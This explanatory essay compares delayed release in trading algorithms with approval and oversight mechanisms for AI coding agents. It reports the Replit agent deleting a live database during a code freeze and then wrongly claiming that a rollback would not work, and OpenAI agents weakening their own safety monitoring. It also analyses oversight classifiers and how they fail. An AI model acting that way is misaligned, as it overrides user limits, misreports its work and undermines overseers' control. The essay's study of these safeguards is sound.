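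An *execution algorithm* is used when a seller has decided to sell but has too much to sell at once. Offering a million shares together would use up the buyers and drive the price down. The software cuts the order into small pieces and sends them to the market over minutes or hours. The simplest version sells equal pieces at regular intervals. A VWAP algorithm, named after its target, the volume-weighted average price, sells more at times of day when trading is usually heavy. A participation algorithm measures how much other people are trading and sells a fixed percentage of that volume.

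European law counts all of these as algorithmic trading. Britain's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reproduces the definition in its *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup. The definition covers software that determines "the timing, price or quantity" of an order with little or no human intervention. A European firm therefore comes under the rules for algorithms even if it leaves only the timing to a program. In America, by contrast, leaving the timing to a broker for a day hardly counts as delegation.

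An execution algorithm releases an order in pieces, each at its own moment, whereas a rifle sight releases a single bullet. The seller can't recall the pieces that have already traded but can still withdraw the rest. The faster the algorithm sells, the less time the seller has to do so.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulators of these markets, published a joint report that September. According to their report, a large investor began at 2.32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. The regulators did not name the investor, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash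 crash'* (2010) notes that the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas.

The investor used a participation algorithm set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time", and it sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of this size, the investor had combined manual trading with algorithms that did consider price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

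High volume normally means that there are plenty of buyers, so it is safe to sell faster. That afternoon, volume was high partly because high-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In 14 seconds just after 2.45 p.m., they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Each trade added to the volume, and so to the amount that the algorithm was due to sell next.

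A simple model shows how strong this feedback can be. Let $B$ be the volume per minute that has nothing to do with the algorithm, and suppose that each contract it sells leads to $h$ further trades as other firms pass it on. The volume in minute $n$ is then

$$V_n = B + 0.09\,(1+h)\,V_{n-1}$$

and if $h$ is less than about 10, it settles at

$$V = \frac{B}{1 - 0.09\,(1+h)}$$

The table assumes that $B$ is 15,000 contracts a minute, close to the average for the trading day. The values of $h$ are illustrative.

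| Further trades per contract sold | Volume per minute | Algorithm sells per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,500 | 1,480 | 51 min |
| 5 | 32,600 | 2,930 | 26 min |
| 8 | 78,900 | 7,110 | 11 min |

If each contract changes hands more than about ten further times within a minute, the volume never settles and the selling speeds up until the order is finished. The model leaves out all other sources of volume, and there were many that day because traders were already nervous about Greek debt.

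The E-mini fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28. Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange, CME, stopped trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

### Whether the algorithm was to blame

CME Group rejected the emphasis on one seller, pointing out in its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010) that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the orders were being filled. Waddell & Reed also objected, arguing in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* that the E-mini rallied during its trade and that it was one of about 250 firms trading at the time. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some market participants were not convinced by the official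 account either.

CME's 9% figure is weaker evidence about the algorithm's effect on the market than it seems. The algorithm's share is 9% in every row of the table because its target was 9% of trading volume. Its share would be about the same whether it had no effect on the market or had driven most of the trading.

Waddell & Reed's point about the rally is stronger. According to the regulators' figures, the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2.45, or roughly 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, at about 6,700 a minute, while the price was mostly rising. The algorithm therefore sold fastest after the crash, so fast selling alone can't have been enough to push the price down.

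The regulators found that among investors with longer horizons, the sellers had sold about 80,000 contracts net by 2.45 and the buyers had bought about 50,000, a gap of 30,000. The algorithm sold 35,000, more than the whole gap. This doesn't prove that there would have been no crash without it, because the others might have traded differently. In 2015 the CFTC itself pointed to a further cause when it accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from near London, of placing large sell orders that day that he never meant to fill. He pleaded guilty to spoofing, as this practice is called, the following year. The algorithm probably helped to start the fall, but it seems unlikely to have been enough on its own.

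The dispute matters less to the question of control than the release condition does. The investor was selling to protect itself against falling prices, but had picked an algorithm that would sell at any price. The algorithm used volume as a proxy for the presence of buyers, and the proxy became unreliable just as buyers were disappearing. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the algorithm tracked a sign of the reason rather than the reason itself, like the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. A person could have cancelled the rest of the order, but would have had to notice the problem and decide within minutes, when an order of this kind had previously taken hours.

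### Citigroup's error of 2 May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the dollar-value field. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the order's size in a field that should have shown its value. But the price feed for that field was down and the software had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting to see 58 million. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden, then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that gave the correct total for the rest of the order, about $196 billion.

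| Stage, from the FCA's account | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| Order as entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by limits that a trader can't override | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | $7 billion |
| Reached the VWAP algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls during the selling | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

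The algorithm was set to spread its sales over the rest of the day, and it began at 8.56 and 40 seconds. Within five minutes an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. At 9.07 the trader looked at a separate risk display, saw a large and growing negative position where there should have been a positive one, and went back to find the mistake. Cancelling the order took several attempts. It stopped at 9.10 and 30 seconds, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

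The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank a total of £61.6 million, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). They found that the main missing control was a hard limit on the total value of an order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The nearest equivalent in London was a warning at $100 million, which was closer to the size of order the trader intended, but the trader could dismiss it. That morning it showed only a message that the order's value was unavailable because market data was missing.

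Another control suspended sales of any share whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the control's threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile. Nobody had reviewed the threshold since, and it was still 15% two years after the reason for raising it had lapsed. The control stopped only eight of the orders.

Human monitoring also failed. The usual monitoring team was on leave. Within six seconds of the start, the system sent 284 alerts about very large orders to the team covering for it, which did not pass them on. As the market fell, that team called other desks and read the news to find out why. A third team's system filtered out most of the alerts, and it sent an email about the problem at 9.31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The Prudential Regulation Authority adds that Citigroup had tested its systems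 individually but not how orders passed between them.

### What withdrawal saved

Less than 1% of the value that had reached the algorithm was traded before the trader cancelled the remaining $188 billion. Automatic controls had already suspended most of those orders, although staff could have released them again. About $24.6 billion was still free to trade, which is the better measure of what the cancellation itself prevented.

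The algorithm sold about $100 million a minute on average, so it made about $350 million in unwanted sales in the three and a half minutes between the trader's first suspicion and the cancellation. If the covering team had acted on the alerts within a minute, perhaps $1.3 billion of the $1.4 billion would not have been sold.

Citigroup's order was wrong from the start, and the long window gave people time to find that out. With weapons, a long window is mostly a danger, because the facts behind the decision go out of date. If the whole order had gone to the market at once, there would have been little left to cancel by 9.07. Slow release helps when the most likely mistake is in the authorisation, someone can see the effects as they build up, and cancelling works. At Citigroup, cancelling more or less worked, but someone saw the effects only because one trader happened to look at another screen.

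### Quoine v B2C2

The Citigroup trader was at a desk while the software sold. But in a Singapore case, nobody on either side knew about the trades as they happened, and the judges had to decide whose knowledge was legally relevant.

B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using software that one of B2C2's directors, Maxime Boonen, had largely written. On 19 April 2017 a fault cut off the program that supplied the exchange with prices from other markets, and most of the offers on the exchange disappeared. The platform's software then wrongly calculated that some customers who had borrowed to trade had too little collateral. As Out-Law explains, it automatically closed out such customers' positions, in effect a stop order that the platform imposed on them. It therefore bought ether on their behalf at any price. B2C2's software was offering ether at 10 bitcoin each, a fallback price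 Boonen had set for times when it lacked market data, while the going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. A summary of the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019) records seven trades at around 250 times the market price. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades had been void from the start because of a *unilateral mistake*. *Algorithmic Contracts*, an article in the Singapore Law Review, explains that this doctrine applies when one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knows it. The leading case in Singapore concerned buyers who had ordered hundreds of laser printers from a website that listed them at S$66 instead of S$3,854. The buyers knew the price was an error, so they could not hold the seller to that price. But B2C2's software didn't know anything, and Boonen learned of the trades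 only afterwards.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal asked whether Boonen, the programmer, knew or should have known that anyone who accepted the software's offer could only be doing so by mistake, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The trial judge had considered Boonen's state of mind only at the time he wrote the software. The Court of Appeal also considered it from then until each contract was made, as WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains.

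The extension matters for anyone who leaves a program running. Suppose Boonen had heard at noon that Quoine's prices had failed, and had left his software on, hoping for a windfall. The trial judge's approach would have excluded that knowledge because it came too late, while the Court of Appeal's would count it against every trade after noon. The duty is close to that of a commander who learns, while the weapon is still in the air, that a bus has stopped beside the target.

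Boonen had heard no such thing. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 when it had no reliable data, and when he saw the trades he sent an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". B2C2 won the case, and Asia Law Network reports that the majority took the email as a sign that he had no sinister intent and had not foreseen the chain of events.

Lord Mance, the fifth judge, would have undone the trades. He thought any reasonable trader who had been watching would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong, and that B2C2 could not fairly keep the profit merely because nobody had been watching. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) describes the dissent as allowing knowledge that a party gains after the trade to count.

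The majority's test is more predictable. People who trade through software need to know that their contracts will stand, and a court can investigate what an actual programmer knew more easily than what an imaginary trader would have thought. But the test gives an advantage to dealers who leave a program to trade in their absence. They may keep the money from a sale at 250 times the market price, whereas a dealer who was offered that price in person would have to ask why. Mance's test removes that advantage because it depends on what a person would have done at the moment of release, but it leaves open how absurd a price has to be. Both tests work best for software that always does the same thing with the same inputs, as B2C2's did. They would be harder to apply to an AI agent that makes purchases its developer did not anticipate.

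### Duties to limit and to stop

Lawmakers have mostly regulated trading software in advance, by requiring limits on the orders it can send and ways to switch it off. The SEC proposed Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, before the flash crash and adopted it in November 2010. A broker with access to an exchange must have controls that block orders if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, or if they look mistaken because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier orders. The broker must keep direct control of these safeguards, review them regularly, and have its chief executive certify them every year. The rule applies to securities and not to futures, so it would not have covered the 75,000 E-mini contracts.

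Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC punished under the rule. On 1 August 2012, a faulty update caused Knight's software to send millions of orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. While trying to fix the fault, its engineers made it worse by removing the new code from the servers where it worked properly. They were at their desks and knew something was wrong, but had no quick and reliable way to stop the orders.

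Since January 2018, the European Union's rules, known as RTS 6, have required firms that use trading algorithms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Firms must also test their algorithms, set maximum order sizes, and be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order. That last duty makes tracing, in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, a matter of record-keeping. Real-time alerts must arrive within five seconds. Britain kept these rules after it left the EU. Citigroup's case suggests that a fast alert achieves little if the person who receives it does not act.

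Britain's financial regulator reviewed trading firms' compliance with RTS 6 and reported in August 2025 that controls had generally improved since its previous review in 2018. But it also found that some firms' yearly self-assessments lacked detail, and that some compliance staff lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the people who build the algorithms.

Neither Rule 15c3-5 nor RTS 6 sets a general time limit like the one for brokers. Their size limits guard against an order that was wrong when someone entered it, but do much less about one that no longer serves its purpose. The firm has to notice that itself.

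### Trades that can be undone

On the evening of the flash crash, the exchanges and FINRA cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from their level at 2.40 p.m. Many of the orders came from ordinary investors. Once customers release an order, they can no longer prevent the trade, but somebody else may still be able to reverse it, which nobody can do for a shot.

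The remedy is rough, though. If a share stood at $40 at 2.40, an investor whose stop order sold it at $15 got it back, because that price was 62.5% lower. An investor whose order sold at $17, which was 57.5% lower, was left with a loss of $23 a share. Cancelling a trade can also hurt the other party. Someone who had bought at $15 in good faith and resold at $35 now owed shares they no longer had.

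A court that can't sensibly reverse a trade can often award money instead. The trial judge in Singapore declined to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin, which had risen enormously in value since the trades, and left B2C2 to claim damages. A firm can accept a release condition that is sometimes wrong if it can pay for the errors. An investor may reasonably use a stop order that sells needlessly one time in twenty, but a rifle sight that fired at the wrong person that often would be intolerable.

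Compensation has limits in finance too. Someone has to prove the loss, and an investor who sold in the worst minute of 2 May 2022 would have had trouble showing that a typing error in London had set the price. The firm also has to survive, and Knight needed a rescue by outside investors within a week.

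## AI agents that act after a person has approved

An execution algorithm follows a procedure that somebody wrote before the order arrived, but an AI agent works out its own steps after it receives a request. The person who approves the request therefore often hasn't seen the actions that will follow. Most of the evidence comes from agents that write and run code, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These agents can also delete files, change databases and publish software.

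### From a request to a tool call

An agent is built around a language model, which only produces text. The surrounding software gives the model a list of tools, such as one for reading files and one for running commands. To use a tool, the model writes a *tool call*, which states the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. The software checks the call against its permission rules, runs it if they allow it, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another tool call or answers the user.

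One instruction can lead to many tool calls. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied 13 million sessions of another coding agent, GitHub Copilot, from June 2026 and counted 761 million calls to language models, about 59 per session, with roughly one tool execution per call. Anthropic reports that in a typical Claude Code session the user writes about four prompts, each of which sets off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. It estimates that people make about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

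A person can approve each action just before it happens. In Claude Code's Manual mode, as Anthropic documented it in November 2026, the agent stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The person sees the exact command, and it runs as soon as they agree. This is the closest an agent comes to an ordinary trigger, because the person's approval determines when the command runs.

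In plan mode, the person approves a plan instead. The agent reads files and proposes changes but doesn't edit anything. Approving the plan switches the session to another mode, where the agent may or may not ask before each edit. Because the plan is in ordinary language, many different sets of commands could fit it.

People can also approve a whole class of actions in advance. A Claude Code user can write a rule that lets the agent run the project's tests whenever it needs to. Codex relies more on a *sandbox*, a restricted area that the operating system enforces. Under the usual settings in mid-2026, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex could edit files and run commands inside the project folder but had to ask before editing anything outside it or using the network. It also had to ask before making any call to an outside app if the app labeled that call as destructive.

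When a schedule or an event starts the agent, such as a nightly timer or a new code submission, nobody can answer an approval prompt. Unattended Claude Code runs therefore start in a mode that refuses any call needing approval, unless the user has set up rules or chosen another mode beforehand. Codex has a setting for such runs that limits it to reading files and stops it from asking for approval. Human control over an unattended run depends on what people decided before it began, as it does with an air-defence battery in automatic mode.

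Increasingly, a second model gives the approval. Claude Code sessions that a person starts in a terminal now begin in *auto mode* by default. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond the request. Codex offers a similar reviewer as an option.

### The gap between check and use

A program can check a condition, assume that it still holds, and act after it has changed. Security engineers call this flaw *time of check to time of use*. For example, a program might confirm that a user is allowed to change a file, and then write to a different file that somebody has put in its place. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) takes its definition of the flaw from a 1996 paper on file access by Matt Bishop and Michael Dilger.

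The standard fix, making the check and the action a single uninterruptible step, is impossible when a person approves a command at nine o'clock and it runs at noon. An agent that acts later has to rely on a record of what the person approved, so the outcome depends on what that record contains.

Suppose that at 09:00 an agent searches a shared folder and finds 40 files that nobody has opened for 90 days. The user approves their deletion, and the agent will delete them at 12:00. At 10:00 another file reaches 90 days unopened. At 11:00 a colleague opens one of the 40, an old contract, because a client has called about it.

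| What the user approved at 09:00 | The contract opened at 11:00 | The file that reached 90 days at 10:00 | Files deleted at 12:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule "unused for 90 days" | Kept | Deleted | 40 |
| The exact list of 40 files | Deleted | Kept | 40 |
| The exact list, with a fresh check of each file | Kept | Kept | 39 |

If the user approved a rule, the agent keeps the contract that somebody needs again but deletes a file whose name the user has never seen. If the user approved an exact list, the agent deletes only files the user saw, but the contract is one of them. The agent deletes 40 files in both cases, so a user who reads only the total afterwards will notice nothing wrong.

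Let $R_t$ be the set of files that meet the rule at time $t$. The rule deletes $R_{12}$, the list deletes $R_{9}$, and the list with a fresh check deletes $R_{9} \cap R_{12}$. A fresh check can therefore take files off the list but never add any, which makes it the safest of the three when deleting a file wrongly is worse than leaving one behind.

The fresh check depends on an accurate record of when each file was last used. Some computers don't record when somebody last opened a file, because doing so slows them down. The agent may also have opened all 40 files at 09:00 to describe them to the user, so that at noon they would all look recently used and the agent would delete none of them. Going unopened for 90 days also doesn't prove that nobody needs a file, since a company may have to keep tax records that nobody has opened for years.

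Anthropic has built parts of this design into Claude Code's auto mode. Its classifier blocks an agent from deleting files in shared temporary folders by pattern or by age, so the agent must give each file's exact path. This rules out the first design in the table for those folders. Claude Code itself also checks for work the user hasn't saved to the project's history before any command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier.

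### Tests on AI agents

Lilienthal and Hong study a shorter gap, between two tool calls by the same agent. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing set of tests in which agents handle banking, travel, office work and messages. They removed tasks that needed only one call and tasks designed to test a different kind of attack, which left 66. They then checked the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand for a call that relies on something an earlier call had read. They found this in 56 tasks, or 85%. This is the share of tasks in which a change at the wrong moment could matter, and does not measure how often agents go wrong.

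They tried three remedies on an agent that used GPT-4o, now an old model:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- An automatic monitor looked for risky pairs of calls. It detected 25% of the vulnerable tasks from the correct sequences, but only 14% from the sequences the agent actually planned.
- Fusing two calls into one cut the average time between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

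The shorter gap is the most convincing result. With all three remedies in place, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, but out of 66 tasks that is a drop from about eight to five, which could easily be chance. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans that Lilienthal and Hong found by hand. A monitor that detects 14% of 55 plans would flag about eight, or 12% of 66, so both percentages probably include only the runs that the monitor flagged.

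The benefit of a shorter gap depends on why the state changes. If somebody opens one of the 40 files every eight hours on average, the chance that this happens between 09:00 and 12:00 is 31%. A check 1.7 seconds before the deletion reduces the chance to about 0.006%, and shortening the gap further would hardly matter. But an attacker doesn't act at random, and one who can see when the agent makes its check may need only a second or two, so shortening those last 1.7 seconds may be the important reduction.

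There is still little research on this problem. A July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers on it. The second tested ten agents that operate web browsers and found the problem common, since a page can change between an agent's plan and its action.

### How people supervise agents

An AI agent keeps running after the programmer walks away from the desk, so the programmer has to be watching and interrupt it to withdraw consent, whereas a soldier only has to let go of the trigger.

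In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code. jc-aiwiki summarises the figures. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 or more did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one prompt), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says experienced users step in when something seems unusual instead of checking each action.

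This is a reasonable way to supervise, but the figures don't show that it works. People who approve each call can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Some of the rise in interruptions therefore probably comes from people switching the prompts off. Interrupting also requires a person to pay attention for as long as the agent works. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, short enough to watch easily, but the longest, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

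Fewer interventions can also mean that the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026).

A newer experiment tested whether people notice a dangerous command when a prompt shows them one. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with an agent. Once per session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

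Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers may have been careless because they weren't protecting their own work, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in these sessions, and a classifier can catch almost anything if it blocks enough. Still, the difference is too large for the testers' circumstances to explain all of it. Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would hardly have helped, because only six testers refused a command that auto mode allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

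In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because if one prompt in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.5%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Many of these rejections are probably about design rather than safety, but they suggest that people use judgement when an agent asks them rarely and about something that matters to them.

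### The case against constant prompting

The experiment suggests that asking for approval less often would help, but not enough. Even a person who stayed as alert as they were at the start of a session would approve about five in six dangerous commands.

People also get annoyed by prompts and remove them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", a programming language in which a command can do almost anything. One settings file always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no restrictions. At Anthropic's last count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

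OpenAI's alternative is to let the agent work freely inside the sandbox and have a separate model review its requests to go outside. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. It refused seven. The agent then found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in three. A person would therefore have answered three questions instead of 720. In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people can mislead the reviewer, and that it never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox.

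An automatic reviewer shortens the time between check and use because it checks the command just before it runs, when the person who made the request may have gone home. But it may lack the information that a fresh check needs. When Claude Code sends actions to its classifier, it leaves out the results of earlier tool calls so that hostile text in a file can't influence the decision. In the file example, it would leave out a new listing that showed the contract had been opened at 11:00. A person who knew about the client's telephone call would judge this case better than the classifier, but the user who approved the deletion didn't know about the call.

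### The Replit freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent should change nothing without his approval. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The command might have been acceptable on a test database or on another day, but Lemkin had forbidden any action at that time.

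When Lemkin asked about the deletion, the agent wrote that it had panicked and had broken explicit instructions. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted. The agent also told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work, but he recovered the data by hand. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) is therefore probably wrong to call the data loss permanent.

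The agent was able to delete the database, so the freeze must have been only an instruction. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that instructions influence what the model tries to do, but only permission rules change what the software allows. Claude Code's classifier does treat a sentence such as "wait until I review before deploying" as a reason to block, and only the user can lift the restriction, even if the agent concludes that the condition has been met. But when a conversation grows long, the software condenses its older parts, and the sentence can disappear. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that forbids the action.

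Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes, including better rollback and a mode in which the agent only plans. According to Tom's Hardware, Replit also planned to enforce code freezes. The most important change was probably the automatic separation of test databases from live ones, because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it, whether or not a freeze is in effect.

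Agents can also read an instruction as permitting more than it does. In two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

### Remedies and their costs

An approval that covers only exact arguments stops the agent from substituting a different action later. Claude Code works this way when a user clears a blocked action in conversation. The user must name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers that action once. If one of the user's own scripts alters an action after the automatic review, Claude Code can refuse to run the altered version. Exact approvals mean more prompts and more reading, since the user has to check 40 file names instead of one rule. File names may not be exact enough,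 because a colleague could save new work under an approved name before the agent acts. The agent can record a fingerprint of each file's contents and refuse to act if it no longer matches, but then even correcting a spelling mistake cancels the approval.

Expiry limits how old an approval can become, as with brokers' orders that lapse overnight. In the file example, a one-hour limit would have made the agent ask again at noon, but the user, who had heard nothing about the contract, would probably have said yes again. Expiry can also leave an overnight job waiting until morning. Claude Code puts a time limit on some of its questions. In auto mode, if an agent in a terminal tries to delete something as important as the user's home folder, Claude Code prompts the user and refuses the deletion if there is no answer within two minutes. The agent can then continue with other work.

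A second check before an irreversible step would have saved the contract. Such a check takes a little time and usually little money, but someone has to decide which steps are irreversible and what to check before each. Codex relies partly on the makers of outside apps to label destructive actions, so it may not show a prompt when a label is missing. The poor results of Lilienthal and Hong's monitor also suggest that software can't yet reliably use tool descriptions alone to decide where such checks belong.

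Delaying an approved action gives people time to object if they are told about it. Without notice or a fresh check, the delay only makes the approval older. If everyone who used the folder had received a message at 09:00 listing the files due for deletion at noon, the colleague could have asked the agent to keep the contract. Notices have to reach people who know something the approver doesn't, and those people will soon ignore them if a dozen arrive every day. Delay is also a drawback when the action is urgent, such as repairing a security fault.

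Undo is the only one of these remedies that still works when nobody notices the mistake in time. If the agent moves the files to a recycle bin for 30 days, the colleague can get the contract back the next morning. But the files still take up space, and personal data someone wanted to erase is still there. Nobody can undo an email that a stranger has read. The agent must also be unable to change or delete the backup. Codex's default sandbox lets the agent edit a project's files but not the folder that stores their earlier versions, so an agent that ruins the files can't also ruin the saved versions.

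For the shared folder, the best combination is probably an exact list of files, a fresh check of each file immediately before deletion, and a recycle bin, which together require only one human approval. A payment or a public announcement can't be reliably undone, so it makes more sense to use a person's attention there, by prompting them just before the action.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has put some of these ideas into law for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that sort job applications and safety components in certain products, so an agent that tidies a shared folder would normally fall outside the category. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be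 able to understand its limits, monitor it, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

A stop button that ends an agent's program at once may not leave the system in a "safe state." If the agent is halfway through moving customer records from one database to another, some records may end up in neither. Stopping it then could do more harm than letting it finish, so the designer has to provide points at which the agent can stop safely.

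Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, and it doesn't limit how old an approval may be. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, it does require two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. This rule sets no deadline for acting after the confirmation, so the identified person might have left the building, or the police might have withdrawn the warrant, by the time somebody acts.

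None of these duties apply yet. An EU amending regulation of 8 July 2026 has them start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product. Systems already on the market before their starting date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore start selling a hiring agent in November 2027 and never have to meet Article 14 for its private customers, as long as it didn't significantly change the design.
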